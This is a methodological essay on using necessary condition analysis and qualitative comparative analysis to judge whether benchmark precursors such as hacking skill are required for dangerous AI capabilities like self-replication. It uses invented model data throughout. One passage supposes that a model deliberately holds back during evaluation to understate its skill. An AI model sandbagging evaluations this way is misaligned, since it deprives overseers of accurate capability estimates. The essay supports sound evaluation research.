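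The formula that Sorjonen and colleagues fitted to their results gives a d of about 0.04 when neither variable is skewed. It gives almost 0.5 with the strongest skews they tried, negative for X and positive for Y, because few cases then have a low X, few have a high Y, and hardly any have both. They applied the formula to an earlier study of 1,594 people, which had found d = 0.25 for intelligence as a condition of creative achievement. Most people have few creative achievements and a few people have many. With an outcome that skewed and an unskewed measure of intelligence, d would be about 0.33 even if the two were unrelated.

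Most recent AI models tend to do well on an established precursor benchmark, and most fail at a dangerous task that only the strongest can do. An evaluator who plots one score against the other should expect the corner for low precursor scores and high dangerous-task scores to be empty, even if the precursor is irrelevant.

ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA* accepts the point about unrelated variables. Dul and two colleagues addressed it with a permutation test. The analyst keeps the precursor scores in place, randomly reassigns the target scores among the models, and recalculates d. Repeating this many times shows how large an empty corner these scores would leave if the two variables were unrelated. Shuffling changes only which model has which target score, so both variables stay as skewed as before. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which d is at least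 as large as in the real data.

There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight scores to the eight invented models, few enough to check them all. Only 58 leave a corner at least as empty as the observed one, so p is about 0.001. With more cases, there are soon too many assignments to check, so analysts take a random sample. *Career adaptability under AI-related employment pressure*, another recent application of NCA, used a sample of 10,000.

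The same count for all nine models gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though model 9 is a poor hacker with a replication score of 0.7. The test can therefore give a significant result for a dataset that contains a clear counterexample. It only checks whether the corner is emptier than expected by chance, which is a much weaker condition than the corner being empty.

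Sorjonen and Melin ran simulations in which X was sufficient but not necessary for Y, and the test was often still significant. They called these results false positives. Dul, van der Laan and colleagues (2019), in *Necessary Condition Analysis*, replied that a false positive, in the statistical sense, can occur only when the two variables are unrelated. In the simulations the variables were related, so the test was right to reject chance. They call it a "minimum statistical test" because it cannot show which kind of relation produced the result. To conclude that X is necessary, ERIM also requires a theory that predicts which corner should be empty, and an effect of some minimum size, such as 0.1.

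The two sides hardly disagree about what the test does. Dul and colleagues are right that it does the limited job of testing whether two scores are unrelated. But nobody supposes that an AI model's hacking and replication scores are unrelated, so rejecting that idea tells an evaluator almost nothing. As Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) point out in *Questionable necessity effects on suicidal ideation*, a correlation between the scores is enough to produce a significant effect. A high p-value is more informative, because it means that chance could easily produce a corner as empty as the one observed, and so the evaluator should not rely on that corner.

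### Chains from a benchmark to a danger

The claim is that replication requires hacking skill, but the evaluator has only a benchmark score. A low score is therefore evidence of safety only if it means that the model has limited skill, and if limited skill means that the model can do limited harm. Dul works out what happens to a requirement across a chain of inferences like this.

Put the benchmark score B, the underlying skill S and the dangerous capability Y on scales from 0 to 1. One of Dul's numerical examples then reads:

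S ≤ 0.4 + 2.0 × B

Y ≤ 0.2 + 1.0 × S

A model that scores zero on the benchmark may have a skill of up to 0.4, and a model with that much skill may reach 0.6 on the dangerous capability. Putting the first limit into the second gives the ceiling for the whole chain:

Y ≤ 0.2 + (0.4 + 2.0 × B) = 0.6 + 2.0 × B

The links have effect sizes of 0.09 and 0.32, but the chain's effect size is only 0.04. Once a model scores 0.2 on the benchmark, the upper limit on Y reaches 1, so the score no longer rules out any value of Y.

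In another of Dul's examples, the requirement disappears when the two limits are combined. The limits are S ≤ 0.4 + 0.7 × B and Y ≤ 0.7 + 0.8 × S, with effect sizes of about 0.26 and 0.06. Together they give Y ≤ 1.02 + 0.56 × B. Since Y can't exceed 1 anyway, even a benchmark score of zero doesn't rule out any level of danger, although the benchmark limits the skill and the skill limits the danger.

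The effect size of a chain is never larger than that of its weakest link, as long as each ceiling lies on or above the diagonal of its plot. Each such ceiling keeps the limit the same or raises it. For example, if the benchmark limits the skill to 0.4, the next link limits the danger to at least 0.4, and usually to a higher value. The rule doesn't cover ceilings below the diagonal, such as most of the eight-model staircase.

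In Dul's chains, each condition also comes before the next and helps make it possible. A benchmark score doesn't make a skill possible; if anything, the skill produces the score. The arithmetic still works because it uses only the upper limits, but the limit in the benchmark link depends on how good the test is, and above all on elicitation. With careful prompting and good tools, a score of zero might mean a skill of no more than 0.4. If the evaluators used a poor scaffold, or the model held back, the same score might be compatible with a skill of 0.8. In the first example, Y could then reach 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so the score of zero would no longer be reassuring, even though the relationship between hacking and replication hadn't changed.

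Evaluators can also check this by plotting the danger directly against the benchmark. If d is much larger than the chain allows, either their estimate of one of the links is wrong, or the corner is empty because something other than the skill, such as a general lack of ability, keeps the low scorers from being dangerous.

### A ceiling that moves

*Prescriptive Scaling*, the study of benchmark scores and computing power, shows how a ceiling behaves when it is estimated from thousands of models. Zhang and colleagues used about 7,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks, none of which tests a dangerous capability. They plotted each model's score after any further training against the logarithm of the computing power used in its initial training. They do not claim that a given amount of computing power is necessary.

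Because Zhang and colleagues found outliers in every model family, they estimated the 0.98 quantile rather than tracing the highest scores. This is the score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of computing power do not exceed. They fitted it as an S-shaped curve that never falls and eventually levels off. For models trained with 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

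They then tested whether the ceiling held for later models. They divided the models from a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period, and counted how many models from the next scored below it. If the ceiling hadn't moved, about 98% should have. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH, too many newer models scored above the ceiling, which kept rising. The ceiling on IFEval also shifted, though less.

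A bottleneck table gives the least computing power needed to reach a given score, so that requirement falls as the boundary rises. If a MATH score of 0.54 took at least 10²⁴ operations in one period, models in the next could reach it with fewer. The earlier figure reflected what developers then knew how to do with that much computing power.

Dul reports a similar shift in World Bank data on national income and life expectancy. The maximum life expectancy possible at an income of about $1,000 a head rose from about 60 years in 1960 to about 75 in 2023. Each year's plot has a clear empty corner and a permutation p-value of 0.001, so an analyst in 1960 would have had good statistical grounds to say that a life expectancy of 75 required a much higher income.

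The AI results give some indication of where to expect such shifts. Zhang and colleagues also compared finished models with versions that had only been through initial training. On benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro, the unfinished versions were already close to the boundary. On MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the boundary moved, they were well below it, so later training had added a lot. Autonomous replication and sabotage probably resemble MATH in this respect, because performance on long tasks depends heavily on further training and on the scaffold. If so, a threshold that evaluators estimate from this year's models may be too high for next year's.

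Dul lists quantile regression among the ways to draw a ceiling but advises caution. A quantile line depends on every case, including those below it, whereas the staircase depends only on the peers. Dul illustrates this with 50 random points under a known ceiling. A quantile line fits the ceiling well at first, but adding 50 points in the lower-right corner pulls it down until it is nearly level, while the lines based on peers stay where they were. The quantile line then makes the empty space look larger than it is, although the true ceiling hasn't changed.

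The same could happen on a leaderboard. Suppose that of 100 models with the same computing power, three score 0.7 on a test and the others score 0.3 or less. The top 2% all score 0.7, so the 0.98 quantile is 0.7. If hobbyists then upload 100 poorly adapted versions of the same models, the three high scorers make up only 1.5% of the total, and the quantile falls to 0.3 or below. The three models are as capable as before, but a score of 0.7 now appears to require more computing power. This error is dangerous because it makes weak models look safer than they are.

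Zhang and colleagues had good reason to accept that risk. They wanted to tell developers what score to expect from a given budget, and one freak result would mislead a developer who planned around it. They also warn that an unusual family of models could do better than their boundary suggests. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger has the opposite priority, because two per cent of 7,000 models is 140, and each of those would be a possible counterexample to a claim of necessity. The staircase takes all 140 into account, but a single faulty score can then hide a real requirement. Evaluators can guard against this by retesting the few models that set the ceiling, which takes much less work than retesting every model.

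## Set-theoretic comparative analysis of models

A ceiling line describes one skill at a time, so it misses a requirement that models can meet in more than one way. Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), Charles Ragin's method for comparing countries, can find such requirements because it compares combinations of skills. The analyst sorts models into sets, such as "models that can hack" and "models that can replicate", and tests whether all the models that can replicate share a skill. The analyst then lists the combinations of skills that occur with replication and simplifies the list to a few alternative combinations.

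### From scores to set membership

The first step is calibration, which turns a test score into membership of a set. Ragin's original version, crisp-set QCA, puts each model either in a set (1) or out of it (0). The later fuzzy-set QCA also allows degrees of membership between 0 and 1. *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree* (Vis and Dul, 2016) describes three points that the analyst fixes: the scores at which a case is fully in the set and fully out of it, and the crossover, where membership is 0.5.

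Suppose an evaluator decides that a model scoring 10% on a hacking test can't hack, one scoring 80% fully can, and the crossover is at 40%. A model that scores 60% is halfway between the crossover and full membership in the set of models that can hack, so a simple linear rule gives it a membership of 0.75. The evaluator is supposed to choose these three thresholds based on what the scores mean. That requires a reason to think that a model becomes more able than unable to hack at 40%, and benchmarks seldom provide one.

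### Testing whether a skill is necessary

The eight invented models from the ceiling analysis already have scores between 0 and 1, so here they can serve as memberships. Let x be a model's membership in the set of hackers and y its membership in the set of replicators. QCA treats hacking as necessary if y is never larger than x, which means that no model lies above the diagonal in a plot of Y against X. Three measures describe how well the data fit this pattern:

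consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

relevance = Σ (1 − x) / Σ (1 − min(x, y))

Here min(x, y) is the smaller of a model's two memberships, and Σ sums over all models. Consistency is 1 if no model is above the diagonal, and falls as models rise further above it; analysts usually require a consistency of at least 0.9. Coverage is low if the set of hackers is much larger than the set of replicators. Relevance approaches 0 if nearly every model can hack, in which case the requirement is trivial.

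None of the eight models is above the diagonal, so consistency is 2.7 / 2.7 = 1.00. Coverage is 2.7 / 3.8 = 0.71, and relevance is 4.2 / 5.3 = 0.79. Writing grammatical sentences, which every model can do, would also have a consistency of 1.00, but its relevance would be 0.

The ninth model, with 0.3 for hacking and 0.7 for replication, adds 0.3 to the numerator of the consistency formula and 0.7 to the denominator. Consistency falls to 3.0 / 3.4 = 0.88, and the claim fails. Coverage and relevance rise slightly, to 0.73 and 0.82, so neither reveals the counterexample.

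That verdict is right, but adding a tenth model that scores 0.6 on both tests would reverse it. Consistency would return to 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.90 and the claim would pass again, although model 9 can still replicate with little hacking skill. Consistency works like an average, so enough models that fit the claim can outweigh any counterexample. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger therefore has to look at each model above the diagonal, whatever the overall consistency.

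The diagonal can also be too strict. Vis and Dul reanalysed 76 observations of countries to see whether strong high-tech exports require a large stock market. The consistency was 0.891, so by the usual rule a large stock market was not necessary, but NCA gave a medium effect (d = 0.23) on the same data. Full membership in the set of strong exporters required a stock-market membership of 0.79, while an export membership of 0.5 required only 0.10. As Vis and Dul point out, the diagonal is only one possible ceiling line, and a real requirement may follow another.

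### What the cut-off decides

With yes/no sets, the result can depend entirely on where the analyst puts the cut-off. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores at least 0.5 on replication, as models 6, 7, 8 and 9 do. The table shows two possible cut-offs for hacking.

| Hacking cut-off | Models that can hack | Dangerous models that can hack | Consistency | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
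| 0.5 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Hacking fails the test at a cut-off of 0.5 and passes perfectly at 0.3, but the lower cut-off tests a weaker claim, that a dangerous model needs at least modest hacking ability. An evaluator could use that claim to clear only models 1 and 2, and the fall in relevance reflects this.

An analyst can always get a consistency of 1.00 by setting the hacking cut-off at the lowest hacking score of any dangerous model. Moving the replication cut-off can have the same effect. If it is set at 0.8, only model 8 counts as dangerous, and model 8 can hack. Evaluators should therefore fix both cut-offs before they see which models replicate, and report how the results change when they move them.

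The choice between yes/no and fuzzy sets also matters, because the consistency formula weights cases differently in the two versions (Rohlfing, 2020). With a hacking cut-off of 0.5, model 9 is one complete exception among four dangerous models. In the fuzzy version, it falls short by 0.4 out of a total of 3.4, a much smaller share.

Fuzzy sets still have to be calibrated. Suppose a harder hacking test gave each of the original eight models half its previous score. The effect size d would stay the same, but if the analyst again used the scores as memberships, consistency would fall from 1.00 to 0.65, even though the models' hacking ability hadn't changed. To correct for this, the analyst would need to know how much harder the new test was.

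### A truth table with two substitute skills

Suppose a model can get into a machine either by hacking it or by persuading someone to reveal a password, and then has to set up a server to run a copy of itself. A model can have or lack each of these three skills, which gives eight combinations. A truth table has a row for each combination and its outcome. The 22 models below are again invented.

| Hacking | Persuasion | Server set-up | Models | Replicate? |
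|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 3 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | no |
| yes | no | no | 2 | no |
| no | yes | no | 2 | no |
| no | no | no | 5 | no |

Of the nine models that replicate, all can set up a server, seven can hack (consistency 0.78) and six can persuade (0.67). Every one of the nine has at least one of the last two skills, so "hacking or persuasion" has a consistency of 1.00; its relevance is 0.62. An evaluator who tested one skill at a time would correctly conclude that server set-up is necessary and that neither hacking nor persuasion is necessary on its own, but would miss this pattern.

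The next step, minimisation, finds this pattern by comparing rows. The first two rows differ only in persuasion, and the models in both replicate. Persuasion therefore makes no difference to a model that can hack and set up a server, and the analyst can drop it from that route. The first and third rows differ only in hacking, so hacking drops out in the same way. Two routes remain:

(hacking **and** server set-up) **or** (persuasion **and** server set-up)

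For larger tables, software does this with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, whose mathematics comes from electrical engineering and analytical philosophy.

With fuzzy scores, a model's membership in a combination is the lowest of its memberships in the parts, and a model with membership x in a skill has membership 1 − x in the absence of that skill. Each model goes in the row where its membership exceeds 0.5. Rutten (2025) points out in *Making degreeness count in QCA* that minimisation then follows yes/no logic even with fuzzy scores. If only some of the models in a row replicate, the analyst sets a threshold, often 0.75 or 0.8, above which the combination counts as sufficient for replication.

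Vis and Dul's export data contain a real example of two conditions that may substitute for each other. A high share of university graduates had a consistency of 0.811 as a requirement for strong high-tech exports, and a high value of cross-border mergers had 0.715, so neither passed on its own. The requirement to have at least one of the two passed, with a consistency of 0.915. The researchers who first published the data had predicted this because they thought both bring in the knowledge a high-tech industry needs.

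Eleven other either/or conditions also passed, most with no theoretical basis. "Many mergers or a large stock market" had a consistency of 0.920, while "*few* mergers or a large stock market" had 0.973. A model's membership in "A or B" is the larger of its two memberships, so adding an alternative can never lower consistency. With enough alternatives, almost any condition will pass. An evaluator who reports that replication requires "hacking or persuasion" should therefore have a reason to think the two serve the same purpose. Here they do, because both give access to a machine.

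### Combinations nobody has observed

With k skills there are 2ᵏ combinations, so ten skills give 1,024 rows. Most of them will be empty, a problem known as limited diversity. *Potential pitfalls in the analysis of necessity and sufficiency* (Schneider and Wagemann, 2012) discusses a study of whether public shaming makes countries obey international fishing rules. The study had five conditions, and its ten cases occupied eight of the 32 rows, leaving 24 combinations unobserved. Evaluators of AI models would probably have a similar problem even with many more cases, because strong models tend to have most of the skills and weak ones few.

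Truth-table rows with no tested models can make a skill look like a prerequisite when it isn't. Suppose nobody had tested the two models in the third row, which can persuade and set up a server but can't hack. The seven remaining replicators can all hack, so hacking would have a consistency of 1.00, and minimisation would leave a single route, "hacking and server set-up". But a model could still replicate by using persuasion instead of hacking.

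The same thing can happen when the row isn't empty. Suppose five models had that combination of skills and two of them replicated. That 40% is below the threshold for sufficiency, so the analyst marks the row "no" and leaves it out of the minimisation. The solution is again "hacking and server set-up", although two models in the data replicated without hacking. Schneider and Wagemann warn against such false necessary conditions. A direct test of necessity would have shown that hacking isn't necessary here, because only seven of the nine replicators can hack. Evaluators should therefore run that test separately and not treat a skill as a prerequisite just because it appears in every route.

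The analysis can also drop a true requirement. Analysts often let the algorithm assign the empty rows whichever outcomes give the simplest solution. Suppose no model in the sample could hack or persuade unless it could also set up a server, so that the fifth, sixth and seventh rows were empty. The simplest solution would then be "hacking or persuasion". This omits server set-up, even though all nine replicators have it, because the algorithm has treated the three empty rows as cases of replication.

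Schneider and Wagemann's remedy, the "enhanced standard analysis", first tests for necessary conditions and then forbids any assumption that contradicts them. Cooper and Glaesser, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, return to the fishing study and argue that this rule causes its own problems. In the server example, the rule would at least restore the missing skill. But in the earlier example, where the persuaders were missing and hacking passed the necessity test, it would do harm by keeping hacking as a requirement when it isn't one.

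### Errors, cut-offs and random data

QCA has no error term, so a single wrong entry can change its result. Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested this on data from sixteen rich countries. The original analysis found two routes to a strong welfare state. Both combined strong unions and a corporatist industrial system with one further condition, either a strong left party or a homogeneous society. Hug first removed one country at a time. This changed the result in two of sixteen runs, those without Ireland or Belgium, because each was the only case showing that one of the conditions could be dropped. Removing two countries at a time changed the result in 24% of runs.

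Hug then kept all the countries but reversed the outcome for one in each run, to simulate a misclassified welfare state. This changed the result in four of sixteen runs. Hug writes that just under 40% of runs kept the original solution when two outcomes were reversed, but it appears in only 21 of the 120 listed results (17.5%). Another 45 runs gave a close variant.

Just one of these errors can overturn a claim of necessity. All seven strong welfare states had strong unions, a consistency of 1.00. Japan had neither strong unions nor a strong welfare state. If someone had wrongly recorded its welfare state as strong, consistency would have fallen to 7/8, or 0.875, and strong unions would no longer have counted as necessary.

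For AI models the opposite error is more worrying, because a poor scaffold can hide the only counterexample.

Hug recommends a test by Braumoeller and Goertz that checks whether there are more counterexamples than measurement error alone would explain. Of ten countries without a strong left party, only Ireland had a strong welfare state. With an error rate of about 6%, one exception in ten could easily be a mistake, so the test didn't reject the claim that a strong left party is necessary for a strong welfare state. But Hug estimates that the test had only about a 40% chance of detecting a false claim.

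In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner reran three published studies with different settings to test the effect of the analyst's choices. In a study of welfare spending in South Korea, three explanatory factors produced nine different solutions, depending on the thresholds. At one setting, the number of solutions more than doubled when the crossover point moved by up to 2.5%. In a study of trade reform in Latin America, raising a threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the conditions for rapid reform. That study was less sensitive to calibration, and at thresholds above 0.5 its results mostly held when the crossover point moved by up to 5%.

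They also added a variable made of random numbers to each study. It appeared in at least one supposedly sufficient combination in 75.2% of runs for the Korean study, 99% for the Latin American one, and 100% for a third, on European foreign policy. An extra variable doubles the number of rows and leaves more of them empty. The algorithm can discard the variable only if two rows with the same outcome differ in that variable alone, and with few cases such pairs are often missing.

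These percentages probably overstate the risk for a careful analyst, because Krogslund and colleagues drew the thresholds at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. The simulations also concern sufficient combinations, while a direct test of necessity has fewer settings and needs no minimisation. The necessity test still depends on calibration, and it can also produce a perfect result by chance.

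In the yes/no version of the nine models, for example, seven reach the lower hacking cut-off of 0.3. Even if hacking had nothing to do with replication, all four dangerous models would be among those seven 28% of the time (in 35 of the 126 ways to choose four models from nine). The consistency of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that hacking is necessary for replication. If an evaluator tried ten irrelevant skills, each present in seven of the nine models, there would be a 96% chance that at least one looked perfectly necessary, assuming the skills are independent.

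*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) adapted a permutation test to QCA and corrected it for the number of hypotheses an analyst tries. Applying the test to a study of Arab Spring protest movements showed that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance. The fuzzy result for the first eight invented models is harder to explain by chance, because only 216 (0.5%) of the 40,320 ways to reassign their replication scores give a consistency of 1.00. As with d, this rules out only chance as an explanation.

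The harshest critics of QCA reject it outright. Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, call it a means of identifying "asymmetric causal illusions". Krogslund and colleagues report that in Lucas and Szatrowski's simulations, variables known to be irrelevant routinely produced false positives. Rohlfing notes that the first of those simulations contained a notorious mistake. Defenders also point out that measurement error and badly chosen variables affect every empirical method. That is true, but a regression at least reports how uncertain its estimates are, whereas a QCA solution looks equally definite whether the data are good or bad.

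A test that is stricter about false positives will also miss more real patterns. Rohlfing (2018), in *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, extends Braumoeller's work to these false negatives. More cases would reduce both kinds of error. But *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* uses simulations to argue that QCA often needs large datasets to recover even a simple causal model, while larger datasets are harder to keep free of errors, to which QCA is very sensitive. An evaluator who collects hundreds of published scores would face the same trade-off, since the laboratories used different scaffolds.

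### Thiem's dispute with Dul, Vis and Goertz

Supporters of QCA and NCA both claim that their method finds necessary conditions, and in 2018 they argued over which one does. They disagree partly about what a necessary condition is. *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (Thiem, 2015) defines X as necessary for Y whenever all cases of Y are also cases of X. X can be an either/or condition, and it doesn't have to cause Y, so wet streets are necessary for rain under this definition. Vis and Dul accept that either/or conditions can be necessary in the logical sense, but regard only single conditions as true prerequisites.

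A condition of this kind can help an evaluator rule out replication even if it isn't what prevents replication. Thiem's definition also admits many conditions. When Thiem reanalysed published QCA studies, allowing either/or conditions and using a consistency threshold of 0.75 rather than the usual 0.9, the enhanced standard analysis excluded every simplifying assumption for 29 of 32 outcomes. Defenders of the procedure replied that many such conditions are so broad that nearly every case meets them, and that a relevance check would reveal this.

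In the 2018 comment, Thiem invented data on 2,232 applicants to a university programme, in which a high score on an entrance test was necessary for admission. He reported that NCA failed to find this requirement and concluded that QCA "achieves what NCA has only been intended to achieve". Dul and colleagues replied that he had coded the test scores backwards, with 2 for a low score and 0 for a high one, so his analysis had tested whether a *low* score was necessary. All 264 successful applicants had high scores. With the coding corrected, NCA gives an effect size of 1, the maximum.

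They also objected that Thiem had judged NCA by whether it could find INUS conditions, which are parts of individual routes to an outcome, even though NCA looks only for conditions that every route shares. Thiem's example had more than 11,000 possible routes to admission, which NCA is not meant to list.

Dul and colleagues are right about the data, but the example doesn't show that either method is better. QCA's necessity test also finds the requirement, with a consistency of 264/264 = 1.00 and a relevance of 0.78. The two methods agree for a single yes/no condition without exceptions. NCA is better at handling requirements that are a matter of degree, but only QCA can detect when one skill can replace another.

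Vis and Dul suggest merging logically equivalent substitutes into one broader condition. An evaluator could merge hacking and persuasion into "gaining access to a machine" and give each model the better of its two scores. NCA could then estimate how much of this broader skill a model needs for replication.

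## What a few models and imperfect tests can show

Ceiling methods and QCA both depend on whether the data contain a counterexample, and only a model with the target capability can provide one. Twelve of the forty invented models in the earlier coding table replicated, so the sample size for this purpose was twelve. For a capability that has only just appeared, the sample may be three or four models.

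### Bounds from a handful of models

Suppose evaluators know of n models that can replicate and find that all n can write code. Let the exception rate, e, be the share of all replicating models that can't code. If the n models are a random sample of those that can replicate, the chance that they contain no exception is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the exception rate:

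e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models with the target, all of which have the precursor | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The same arithmetic that required 299 failed trials to rule out a success rate of 1% applies here to the number of models. Evaluators with enough money can run more trials, but they can't easily obtain more models that replicate.

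In the tests by Pan and colleagues, all eleven systems that replicated had a LiveBench average above 39. Eleven cases without an exception put an upper bound of 24% on the rate of exceptions, but only if the researchers chose the threshold before seeing the results. If they took it from the results, no replicating system could have fallen below it, so the absence of exceptions is not evidence that replication requires a score above 39.

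### Models with a common origin

The formula treats each model as separate evidence. Suppose that six of ten replicating models were adapted from one openly released base model that could already write code. All six inherited that skill, so they would be able to code even if replication didn't require it, and together they provide little more evidence than one model. Suppose also that one developer trained two of the others on the same data, and that the last two were trained on the outputs of the same larger model (distillation). The ten models then represent as few as three independent cases, and the upper bound could be as high as 63% instead of 26%.

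Researchers have measured how alike models are by checking whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate substantially more when two models share a developer or a base architecture. Models from different developers aren't independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text, adapt or distil common base models, and evaluate on the same benchmarks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

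*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated within a model family than between other pairs of models. Correlations between different models' errors still ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 on its four datasets. Counting developers instead of models would therefore remove only part of the dependence between results.

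The models that matter most here are the first to show a dangerous capability, and their errors may be the most alike. These models will probably be among the most capable, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. If the average correlation between n cases is ρ, then

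effective n = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on each package. The variance in the number of yes votes was about three times what independent models would have produced. This implies a correlation of 0.52, at which five models count as only 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models count as 1.8 and a thousand as just under two. Using 1.8 instead of ten in the formula for the exception rate raises the bound from 26% to about 81%. That figure is only an illustration, because the published correlations describe answers to test questions, and replicating models might be more or less correlated in whether they can code.

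Evaluators who don't know which models are related can look for signs of it in the models' outputs. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene, and calculates the genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied both PhyloLM and its own diversity measure to 30 models, and the two methods ranked pairs of models differently. An evaluator could use either to spot close relatives, but neither gives an agreed count of independent cases.

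### Empty corners and long lists of candidates

Even when models are independent, a sample may by chance contain none that can replicate but cannot code. If 80% of all models can code, the probability that five replicating models can all code is 0.8⁵ = 0.33, even if coding has nothing to do with replication. It takes 14 replicating models to bring this probability below 5%. If 90% of models can code, it takes 29, and if only half can, five are enough. The more common a capability is, therefore, the more replicating models are needed to support the claim that it is a precursor.

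The problem gets worse when evaluators try many candidates. Suppose they check twenty irrelevant benchmarks, and 80% of models pass each one. On average, all five dangerous models will pass six or seven of these benchmarks, making them look like prerequisites. The average is the same if the benchmarks are related to one another, but the false prerequisites then tend to appear together, which could make them look like a coherent set of required skills.

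The simplest correction for testing several candidates is to divide the significance threshold by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates, each must reach 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which would take 27 dangerous models if 80% of models pass each benchmark. Trying several cut-offs for the same skill also counts as testing several candidates.

A permutation test often can't reach such a threshold. Four models have only 24 orderings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.042, even if the scores line up perfectly. That is just low enough for one candidate but too high for two. Six models have 720 orderings, which is enough for twenty candidates, but only if the real ordering is the most extreme one.

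It is therefore better to start with a short list of precursors that have a plausible mechanism. Dul makes a similar point about exploratory studies that report many necessary conditions. Some of these conditions are trivial or theoretically meaningless, and the analysts could have seen this before collecting data.

Tests on small samples can also miss real requirements. Dul (2024), in *How to sample in necessary condition analysis (NCA)*, simulated how often the permutation test detects a requirement that exists. With ten cases and a true effect size of 0.30, the test detected it between 18% and 38% of the time, depending on the ceiling line and on how the cases were spread below it. With fifty cases, it did so at least 81% of the time. Every model tested counts as a case, whether or not it is dangerous. If a test on ten models finds nothing significant, the precursor may still be necessary.

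### Effect sizes that fall as the sample grows

A corner can be empty just because the sample is too small. Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, simulated two variables with a fixed correlation of about 0.40. The mean effect size d dropped from 0.201 with 250 cases to 0.172 with 10,000, because a larger sample contains more unusual cases and some of them fall in the corner.

Increasing the number of cases fortyfold reduced the effect by only about a seventh, to 0.172, which is still usually labelled a medium effect. An ordinary correlation was enough to produce it. An evaluator with results for 10,000 models could therefore find a clear empty corner even if the behaviour doesn't require the capability.

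ERIM's guide to NCA's statistics also reports that d tends to be too high in small samples. In its simulations, the estimate approached the true value as the sample grew, but those simulations included a real ceiling. NCA assumes that both variables have a minimum and a maximum. For unbounded variables, such as those with a normal distribution, the true effect size is zero, and any empty corner results from the limited sample.

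Supporters of NCA can therefore reply that an ordinary correlation is the wrong kind of data for it. But evaluators can't easily tell which kind they have. Benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%, but those limits come from the test and don't imply that one skill sharply limits another. Evaluators could recalculate d as new models appear, since it should settle above zero if the requirement is real. Feraco's results suggest that checking this would take far more models than evaluators are likely to have, and progress in training or scaffolds could move the ceiling in the meantime.

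Finer grading and more noise in a benchmark can raise d, as can the choice of scale. When Feraco increased the number of response categories from four to seven, d roughly doubled, from 0.080 to 0.165, while the correlation barely changed. More reliable measurement raised the average correlation from 0.255 to 0.366 but lowered d from 0.132 to 0.087.

### Choosing the models to test

A small sample is much more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting it, because one confirmed counterexample is enough to refute it. Dul therefore recommends a sample of "at least one, but the more the better".

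How evaluators choose cases affects how well those cases support a claim, an issue political scientists argued about long before anyone applied it to AI. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that researchers testing whether a condition is necessary should select cases by their outcome, although statistics textbooks warn against doing so because it biases a regression. To find out whether social revolutions require a crisis of the state, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis came before each one, ignoring crises without a revolution because they have no bearing on the claim.

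Dion uses Bayes' rule to work out how many revolutions this takes. One hypothesis is that a crisis precedes every revolution, and the other is that a crisis precedes only a share q of them. If the two are equally likely at the start, and n revolutions all follow a crisis, then

P(crisis is necessary | data) = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

With q = 0.5, the probability rises to 67% after one revolution, 94% after four and 97% after five. Dion concludes that five cases can be enough for 95% confidence.

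This seems to conflict with the earlier bound, under which five cases cannot rule out an exception rate of 45%. The results differ because Dion's calculation considers only two exception rates, zero and 50%. Five cases make 50% unlikely but are only weak evidence against 10%. An evaluator worried about rare exceptions needs more cases. For q = 0.9, Dion's table requires 29 (exact arithmetic gives 28), and for q = 0.99 the formula requires 293.

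The choice of q also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the precursor. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found two Latin American revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, that followed no military defeat. A looser measure of foreign threat would have turned both into supporting cases, but it would also have covered dozens of countries that had no revolution. Dion correctly replies that those countries are irrelevant to a claim of necessity, but if nearly every country counts as threatened, q is close to 1 and a handful of revolutions can't support the claim.

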